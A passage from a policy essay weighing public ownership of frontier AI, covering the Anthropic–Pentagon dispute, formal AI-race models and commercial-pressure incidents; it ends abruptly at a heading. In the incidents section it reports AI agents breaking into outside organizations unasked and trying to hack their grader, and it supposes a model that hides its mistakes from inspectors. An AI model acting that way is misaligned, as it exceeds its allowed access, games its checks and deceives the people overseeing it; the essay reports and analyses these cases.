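Some critics of state ownership think markets build better technology than governments do, and that the state should stick to making the rules. Others agree with Aschenbrenner and Belfield that racing is dangerous but doubt that a government project would solve the problem.

### Referee and player

Vikram Khanna, who answered Baig and Annett in The Straits Times in July 2026, wants the state to be a referee rather than the main player. He splits the industry into frontier models, the chips and data centres they run on, and the thousands of companies that build products with them. He thinks the argument from catastrophe applies only to the models, and that nationalizing a delivery company's chatbot, for example, would protect nobody.

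In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected even partial public stakes. Most of his case is about innovation and free speech, and some of it supports the case for public ownership. He objects that nationalization would bring "extensive review procedures" and licensing, but someone worried about untested models might want those.

His better argument is that an owner makes a poor regulator of itself. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to confuse the public's interest with that of the companies it relies on. An owner has even more reason to confuse the two. Suppose a government owns a laboratory and has promised its next model to the army by June. In May, government inspectors find that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. If they report this, ministers have to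 tell voters why the model is late and what the delay will cost. If a private company had built the model, the ministers could blame the company. Public bodies also sometimes escape penalties that a private company would have to pay.

Kahn was writing about regulators of private companies, though, so his warning also applies to Khanna's referee. He later helped to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air fares, because he thought it served the airlines. A state can also separate the two jobs. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. One department could own an AI laboratory while another inspected it, but both would answer to the same president, so the inspectors would be less independent of the laboratory than if a private company owned it.

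Thierer also points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. So a government will overrule managers when enough voters care. But the people a future AI accident would harm don't yet know it, so they are a much weaker lobby than steelworkers who know they stand to lose their jobs.

### Whether one project would race less

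Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make the most careful version of the second kind of criticism in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They ask what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several.

A single state-owned project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway. Competition also gives companies some incentives to improve safety, which a single project would lose. Companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

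State ownership could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips in a single state project should increase the American lead. But China might respond by merging its own developers or trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. The project might also lose time to bureaucracy. And a government that creates a project to beat China will find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead.

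In the earlier example, a merger lengthened the possible pause from two months to ten. If China merged its own developers and gained four months, the project would still have six, more than the original two. But a law that made all the American developers pause together would give them the full ten, and would probably alarm Beijing less. The case for merging therefore depends heavily on whether regulation can achieve the same result. Hadshar and Davidson think it is "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western companies, though they list this among the ways they might be wrong.

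On security, they expect a single project to be harder to steal from, partly because it would have more money and government help. It would also attract more determined thieves, who might act before its defences were ready. They conclude that centralizing is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive. They think the government could instead secure several companies, by protecting them or requiring them to protect themselves.

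That last step faces a good objection. If several projects hold equally dangerous models, a thief only has to rob the worst-defended one. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of losing their weights each year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company is robbed is about 27%, so a single project could be more than twice as likely to be robbed as any one company and still be safer than the three together. The same arithmetic applies to loss of control, because every extra project adds another chance that someone will build a system nobody can stop. This arithmetic overstates the risk if the worst-defended company has a much weaker model, or if all the developers use similar methods and so tend to fail together. Even so, with several companies, a government has to make sure each one is secure.

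Finally, a single project would have much more power than any one company, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose dangerous work. Someone inside could train a system to secretly serve them, with no rival laboratory to notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has a related worry about secrecy. A government could write checks into the project's rules, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring those checks once it had enormous power.

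They think it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but they tentatively guess that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. They haven't modelled the trade-off, and someone who thinks loss of control is much more likely could accept most of their analysis and still want a single project.

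They also concede that both arrangements need a competent government to work well, either to run the single project or to regulate the companies. This is a problem for critics who don't trust the state to own frontier AI but rely on it to regulate the companies that do.

### What the American government asked for

A government has an army to equip, rivals to beat and elections to win, so it may not use frontier AI for what the public needs. Government weapons programmes have also had serious accidents. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, showed some of what the US government wanted from frontier AI.

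The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it insisted on "all lawful uses", according to a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

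In January 2026 the Department of War issued a strategy that called the military's adoption of AI a "race" and ordered an "AI-first" fighting force. It also redefined responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and required "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services, according to Defense One (2026).

Anthropic wouldn't accept those terms. In February a senior official said the department would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then gave Amodei until the end of that week to drop the restrictions. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails* reports that the department would otherwise cancel a $200 million contract and either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production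 Act to force it to adapt Claude. That law lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. He left open the future use of fully autonomous weapons, but said that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. The department hadn't accepted his offer to work with it on making them more reliable. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

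On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He accused the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*. Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk the same day and said the military must have "full, unrestricted access" to Claude for every lawful purpose.

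The government has a serious argument that voters can remove a president who misuses the army and courts can stop him, while Amodei is unelected. A model that refuses to help in the middle of an operation could also get soldiers killed. The department showed the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic later resolved the refusals, but the evidence about the operation is harder to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations.

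The two sides don't even agree on what Anthropic forbids. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on CNBC in November that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits would be far broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

### The courts and the other suppliers

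A supply chain designation lets the department bar its contractors from using a company's products in their work for it. But Hegseth said that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic at all. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the law gave him no such power. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter, which came in March, was narrow in scope.

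The department had made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one, finding that it violated Anthropic's right to free speech and that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in that case covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might manipulate a system. The majority thought that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, whatever the company's motives. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

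Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. By September, the Defense Department was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

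OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Hegseth's announcement. It says its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like those it punished Anthropic for demanding, though the wording may differ in ways that matter. The episode fits The Cairo Review's view that the fight was really about who gets to set the limits.

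A government that owned Claude would have set the limits on its use itself. It would have had no supplier to negotiate with, and no company could have sued it. Employees could still have resigned or gone to the press. Private ownership gave the public a bit more protection, because Anthropic could refuse publicly and make the government defend itself in court, but it didn't stop the government from buying from someone else.

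The dispute is weaker evidence about whether a government would test models properly before releasing them, and the administration's record on that is mixed. It rejected a licensing system for frontier models in its June executive order, which makes Hadshar and Davidson's hopes for regulation look less likely to be met. But around the same time it restricted Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged ready for release, so it was more cautious than Anthropic about that model even though it was less cautious about weapons.

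### One government or any government

Supporters of public ownership can reply that all this counts against the Trump administration, not public ownership. An allied consortium or an independent commission might have drawn the same lines as Anthropic, or stricter ones. Hadshar and Davidson give this reply some support, since they think the difference between good and bad versions of a project matters much more than whether there is one project or several. It is also unfair to compare a real government with an unusually stubborn company. Elon Musk appeared to take the Pentagon's side, according to Breaking Defense, so there might have been no dispute if he had owned Claude.

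The reply works better for some proposals than for others. A project that answers to the president passes to whoever wins the next election, so its supporters have to ask how it would behave under the president they would trust least. An American project that started soon would start under the government that wrote the January strategy. Giving allies votes, or appointing commissioners whom a president can't easily dismiss, would make it harder for one administration to redirect a project. These safeguards might not be enough, since Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against a company in which the government had no votes.

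## What formal models say about profit and racing

Supporters of public ownership blame racing on profit, and supporters of a single project blame it on the number of developers. Both camps also think developers ignore much of the harm they risk. Economists and game theorists have built models that treat profit, the number of developers and the share of harm developers ignore as separate numbers, which lets them change one and see how the danger changes. The models can show whether a remedy would work if the diagnosis were right, but not how hard real companies are racing, because the modelers chose most of the numbers.

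### Capability, safety and enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

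Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can accept defeat and get (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which pays about s − Δ. It accepts defeat if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would overtake it. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

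Profit matters here only as one possible source of enmity, meaning how much a competitor minds losing to a rival. A company minds losing because the winner takes its customers, but a government might mind even more if it expected the winner to dominate it. Two state laboratories could therefore race more dangerously than two companies.

A merger between the leader and the runner-up improves safety by widening the gap to the next team. If the third team is 0.5 behind the leader and enmity is 0.5, the merged team can raise its safety from 0.4 to 1. This is a simple version of Aschenbrenner's argument about the lead. It works because the leader in the model can use its lead only for safety, and Aschenbrenner couldn't promise that a government would do the same.

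In the model, knowing more about capabilities can also make disaster more likely. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any capability, even its own, and about 67% if every team knows them all. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Teams take the least care over safety when they learn that their capabilities are nearly equal.

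The teams choose once and can't respond to what the others do. The model also doesn't include the passage of time, so no team can wait for safety research to catch up, and it leaves out everyone outside the race.

### The prize, impatience and ignored harm

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) added timing to the race between labs. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A larger share ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of every lab.

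Each lab tries to maximize

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The term e^(−H) is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, where H is the hazard that builds up over the period, and e^(−rT) discounts for a wait of T months at a rate r of 0.25% a month. Π is the prize for commercial leadership, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth even if it loses.

Gan then asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay. He calls the hazard that such a month removes, if every lab waits, V. A V of 1% means that H falls by 0.01, which at low levels of risk is about one percentage point off the chance of catastrophe. With N equal labs, one lab's delay removes only V/N. The month costs that lab r in discounting, and it also costs the lab some of its chance at the prize. That second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds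 and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Setting the benefit equal to the costs and multiplying by N gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If a common rule makes all the labs wait together, no lab loses ground and the delay removes the full V, so the threshold for waiting is V = r. In Gan's baseline, with three labs, a κ of 7.5% a month and a π of one half, a racing lab won't wait a month unless V is at least 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

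| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs that count the harm to one another but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Three labs with no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
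| Three labs under a common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

(The figure of 37 months is a calculation from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The other figures are his.)

Removing the contest for the prize cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If the labs first start counting the harm they do to one another, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then cuts it to 6%. In that order, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the improvement.

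The order in which the contest and the ignored harm are removed matters because their effects multiply. The racing condition for three labs is 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), or 8.25%, where 0.25% comes from impatience, 2.5% comes from the contest, and the factor of 3 arises because each lab ignores the harm to the other two. Removing only the contest leaves 0.75%, while removing only the ignored harm leaves 2.75%. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the combined effect.

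Competition for a prize that only one lab can win drives the labs in this model, and the algebra doesn't require that prize to be money. Labs under the common rule want money just as much as racing labs do, and the rule is the one that maximizes their joint payoff. By Gan's formula, each lab's expected payoff would be more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race. The 65% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from the profit motive.

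The ignored harm is also much narrower than the kind that worries supporters of public ownership, because it covers only the damage one lab does to the value of the others. The model leaves out the billions of people who own no part of any lab, as well as the benefits customers would get from having better AI sooner.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan describes his figures as an illustrative scenario and doesn't claim to estimate the risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets κ to the value that makes them choose that share. In the model, the contest therefore accounts for all the speed that impatience and ignored harm can't explain. If real labs move fast for some other reason, such as thinking the danger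 is small, this method would attribute that speed to the prize too.

The result depends a lot on how dangerous AI is. The prize accounts for more of the gap when AI is very dangerous, because without it fear would slow the labs down. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, or 44% on average. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and ignored harm alone would push labs past his assumed speed, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, though not for a full-speed takeoff.

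It also depends on how much arriving first is worth. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies that enter a market late can copy the leader and sometimes outdo it. If a head start matters half as much as Gan assumes, the takeoff period lasts 29 months and the risk falls to 49%. They also called the assumption that companies care only about profit a kind of worst case, since other motives usually favour care, and warned that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can make them behave that way.

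Gan's most serious omission for policy is foreign rivals. His common rule delays the American labs by 51 months, which gives a Chinese developer more than four years to overtake them. The row that limits the delay to 12 months better shows what a country with a modest lead could do alone, and there the risk falls only from 75% to 47%. The labs in the model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period and never change speed. The common rule sets their research share at 0.06%, which is almost a complete pause, and real companies with bills to pay would find that much harder to accept.

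*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries instead of several companies. Each country chooses between a moratorium and a race. Racing improves its odds of winning against a country that has paused, but lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. W plays much the same role as enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If W is small, even a selfish government has little reason to race. The model leaves out the companies inside each country, while Gan's leaves out other countries.

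### Fewer developers

In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four. It rises because, with more labs, each one ignores a larger part of the harm and has more rivals to take the prize from.

Gan assumes at least two labs and doesn't draw any conclusions about who should own them. If we set N to 1, the contest term disappears because it contains N − 1, and Nr becomes r. A single lab therefore stops at V = r, the same point as under the common rule, with a takeoff period of 69 months and a 6% risk. The owner's identity doesn't appear in this calculation, so a private monopolist that cared only about profit would go as slowly as a public one. In this model, the slowdown comes entirely from merging the labs, and public ownership adds nothing to it.

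The result holds under some changes to the assumptions. If the merged lab had three times as many chips, it could keep the same pace by devoting one-third as large a share of them to research. Gan also considers a version in which each lab is a separate source of danger, so closing two of the three removes two-thirds of the danger. A single lab would then move a little faster than under the common rule, because it would start out safer, and the risk would be about 4%.

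A state might still be the only body that could arrange such a merger, since competition law would probably stop the companies from merging on their own. The model also doesn't include the power that a private monopoly over frontier AI would have, which is the sort that worries Hadshar and Davidson.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting the industry makes it more dangerous, but for a different reason. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

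Extra money tends to reduce the risk when there are fewer companies than that critical number, because they can afford more safety as well as more speed, but it increases the risk when there are more. A government that wants to fund several rival developers, as the US-China Commission recommended, would need to know whether the number of developers is above or below the critical number.

Adding competitors does not always make things worse in these models. In Polborn (2025), danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. In that model, the most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity are stable. In Gan's version with a separate danger at each lab, individual labs can also slow down as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. The models support going from two developers to one more consistently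 than going from five to three.

### Public money without public votes

Gan doesn't discuss public shareholdings, but his formula implies that a passive stake would not slow the race. Suppose a public fund takes half the shares of every lab and has no say over decisions. The other shareholders get half of U, and whatever research share maximizes U also maximizes half of U. The racing condition doesn't change either, because π is a ratio and both the prize and the rest of the industry's value have shrunk by half. The labs still take 18 months, with a 75% risk. The size of a passive stake therefore makes no difference under competition, as in the earlier result for a single developer.

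A tax on the prize alone can slow a race, unlike a public stake that takes the same share of everything the labs are worth. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times what each lab has if it loses. If the state took two-thirds of the prize and nothing else, π would fall from a half to a quarter. Gan ran that case to test how much the size of the prize mattered, and did not propose a tax. In that case, the labs spend only 8% of their computing power on capability research, and the risk falls to 49%.

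Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a voluntary measure similar to that tax. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Adding this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues makes losing the race less bad, because the losers also care about the good causes that the winner funds.

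How much this helps depends on how the companies feel about the donations. Suppose that in the earlier race, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner must donate half its prize, and the companies consider money going to the chosen causes 40% as bad as a disaster, compared with 50% for a rival's victory. The winner's payoff is now 0.8 times its safety level, and the loser's is 0.55 times that level. The loser gets 69% of what the winner gets, up from 50%, so enmity has in effect fallen to about 0.31. The leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64.

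If the companies care nothing for the causes, the donation reduces the winner's and loser's payoffs in the same proportion, and the leader's safety goes back to 0.4, as with a passive stake. A public fund could slow the race slightly if founders and investors valued what it paid for. But a citizen's dividend of a thousand dollars won't do much to compensate a founder worth billions for losing.

Bova and colleagues find that companies would often gain by signing the promise, especially when the race is very dangerous. They suggest that it should take effect only if every competitor signs. They assume that the winner will keep its word, but acknowledge that a company with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt attempts to enforce the promise.

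### Control of one lab or all of them

A public shareholder that controlled every lab could end the race in Gan's model. Gan doesn't claim this either, but it follows from his formula. The shareholder has the same stake in the winner whichever lab wins, so it gains nothing from making one lab hurry, and it could order all of them to follow the common rule. A private fund that controlled all the labs would have the same incentive, and a law could impose the same rule without changing who owns the labs. A public shareholder might also consider the interests of people who own no shares, but the model can't show how much difference that would make.

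The Sanders bill comes close to this arrangement, but its antitrust clause appears to rule out the coordinated delays that would end the race.

Controlling one lab reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. Suppose a government nationalized one of Gan's three labs and slowed it to the pace set by the common rule. Gan calculates the effect of such restraint but doesn't consider who would order it. The other two labs would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. If the nationalized lab slowed down less, its rivals might not slow down at all, and could even speed up if the prize is small compared with what a losing lab keeps.

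Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of them teach. This is the best support any of these models gives to a public option, which would otherwise be just another competitor. But it depends on rivals believing that the project will stay slow, which is hard for a government to guarantee when it might lose the next election or panic about China.

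Gan also applied his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that it won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and each lab still gains as much from going faster. But it could make the race safer. If it led every lab to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by racing harder. If the labs spent the same share on safety under a common rule, the risk would be 4%. The model can't show whether the audits would be any good.

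### When companies slow down by themselves

Labs in Gan's model choose a speed once, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximizing companies can change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge improves steadily, but more slowly than the companies can advance their AI. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only if the leading company's AI exceeds what safety researchers can handle.

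The companies can pace themselves without government involvement. When they are level at the safety line, they advance together only as fast as safety does. If one breaks away, the other races until it catches up, so the leader accepts extra danger for only a temporary advantage. Whether this pacing holds depends on the level of risk. The companies race when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, and the companies could do either depending on what each expects from the other. In that middle range, a government might stop the race by changing those expectations, without buying shares in either company.

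As a rough example of what "high" means, suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race, and that safety advances at half their racing speed. Keeping pace with safety then limits profit growth to 5% a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, self-interest leads the companies to prefer pacing only if racing carries a risk equivalent to at least a 5% chance of disaster each year. Faster safety progress and more patient owners both make pacing easier. A public owner might be more patient, though politicians facing an election might not be.

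Hidden progress makes pacing harder. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a company can get ahead for a while without its rival noticing. The longer the rival takes to notice, the bigger the lead the company can build and the more tempting it is to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model set their safety levels only once. They can use what they know about a rival to decide how many corners to cut, but can't respond if the rival speeds up later. When companies can respond to each other's moves, being watched gives each of them a reason not to cheat. A public owner or a regulator could make labs reveal their internal models to one another. If a government ran its project in secret, a foreign rival would find it harder to trust that the project had slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results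 might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

This model has only two companies, and neither has to pay for safety research, which advances by itself. It also leaves out the harm that a disaster would do to everyone else. If the companies took some of that harm into account, they would find it easier to pace themselves. This is the model's most direct support for owners who care about the public.

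People playing a race game don't always behave like the companies in formal models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players copied their opponents' recklessness, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. In each round, two players choose between a safe move worth 1 unit of progress and an unsafe one worth 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or half that in a tie. The winner's chance of then losing everything rises with their share of unsafe moves, reaching 90% in the riskiest version for a winner who played unsafe in every round.

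Even in that version, a player gains a lot by cutting corners a little against a careful opponent. If both players are safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each, including a small award for each round. A player who makes one unsafe move wins outright and has only a 10% chance of losing everything, so its expected score is about 99 points.

If laggards are more reckless, a merger that gives one project a huge lead could make its remaining rivals more dangerous, whereas Armstrong and colleagues would expect them to give up. But the rules of the game may explain part of this finding. Only the winner can suffer a disaster, so a player who expects to lose can make unsafe moves without expecting to suffer for them. The assumption that danger falls only on those who take risks goes back at least to *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of the same kind. It might fit a company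 that risks its reputation on a faulty product, but a company that lost a race for frontier AI could still be harmed by the winner's mistakes.

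## What AI companies have done under commercial pressure

A company might skip a safety test because of money, prestige, fear of a rival or a mistake. A public owner would also be susceptible to the last three. Since 2024, the leading developers have rushed tests, withdrawn a promise and lost control of AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers. They have also stopped work several times when continuing would probably have been more profitable.

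### One week of testing

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. Employees told the newspaper that managers had set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, had resigned in May and said publicly that safety had been losing out to products.

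It's hard to tell how much of this was about profit. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference and gave it to free users as well as paying ones. That looks more like an attempt to upstage Google than to collect revenue quickly, although upstaging Google would also make it easier to raise money. GPT-4o wasn't capable of causing a catastrophe, so the short tests did no great harm. But a company that sets a release date before it sees the test results could do the same with a model that is capable of causing one.

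### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't good enough for them. A rewritten policy without that promise took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

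The condition about a lead suggests that fear of rivals was the main reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still argues that a halt would be wrong, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the same week the new policy took effect, Anthropic also risked a $200 million Pentagon contract to keep its limits on military use, which a company that cared only about revenue would not have done.

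Profit and fear of rivals are hard to separate in a business, though, because rivals do their damage by taking customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its competitors unless it automated AI research. The new condition is also convenient, because a pause hurts a company much less when it is far ahead than when the race is close, so what remains of the promise applies when it is easiest to keep. But a state laboratory that was afraid of China might adopt the same condition.

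### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that nobody had asked the agents to do this, and that they also tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the internet. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026.

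Error is the best explanation for these incidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to gain from them. But commercial pressure may have contributed to the errors. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had access for months during training to what amounted to a shared message board, and the company noticed only after the attack. That suggests too little monitoring, and a company in a hurry may prefer to assign its engineers to other work. Blaming profit with any confidence would require evidence that a manager refused a request for better monitoring because of the cost or the delay. The two companies failed in similar ways, which might point to a shared commercial pressure, but they also use similar methods, which could explain the similarity.

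*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation, describes a case that shows how carelessness and weak incentives can combine to cause harm. In 1937 the drug company S. E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Massengill had no commercial reason to poison its customers, but no law required it to test whether the medicine was safe. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

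### Selling shares in a dangerous product

OpenAI and Anthropic filed in June 2026 to go public, as Schneier and Sanders note. Anthropic published its prospectus in October, after its revenue had reached $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Nearly a third of the filing was about risks. Anthropic acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

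An admission like this doesn't prove that Anthropic cuts corners. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly because disclosing them helps their defense if shareholders sue.

Anthropic's spending plans are better evidence of pressure. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is almost 25 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate. The company therefore has to keep growing very fast and would struggle to afford a long pause. It could easily afford a short one, because it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which raised another $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The pressure is therefore more likely to limit the length of a pause than to prevent one.

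Public shareholders will have some votes but not enough to outvote the founders, so the Los Angeles Times column exaggerates slightly when it says they will have "zero voice". Investors can still put pressure on the company by selling their shares, because a lower share price makes founders and employees poorer and raising money more expensive.

### When the companies stopped

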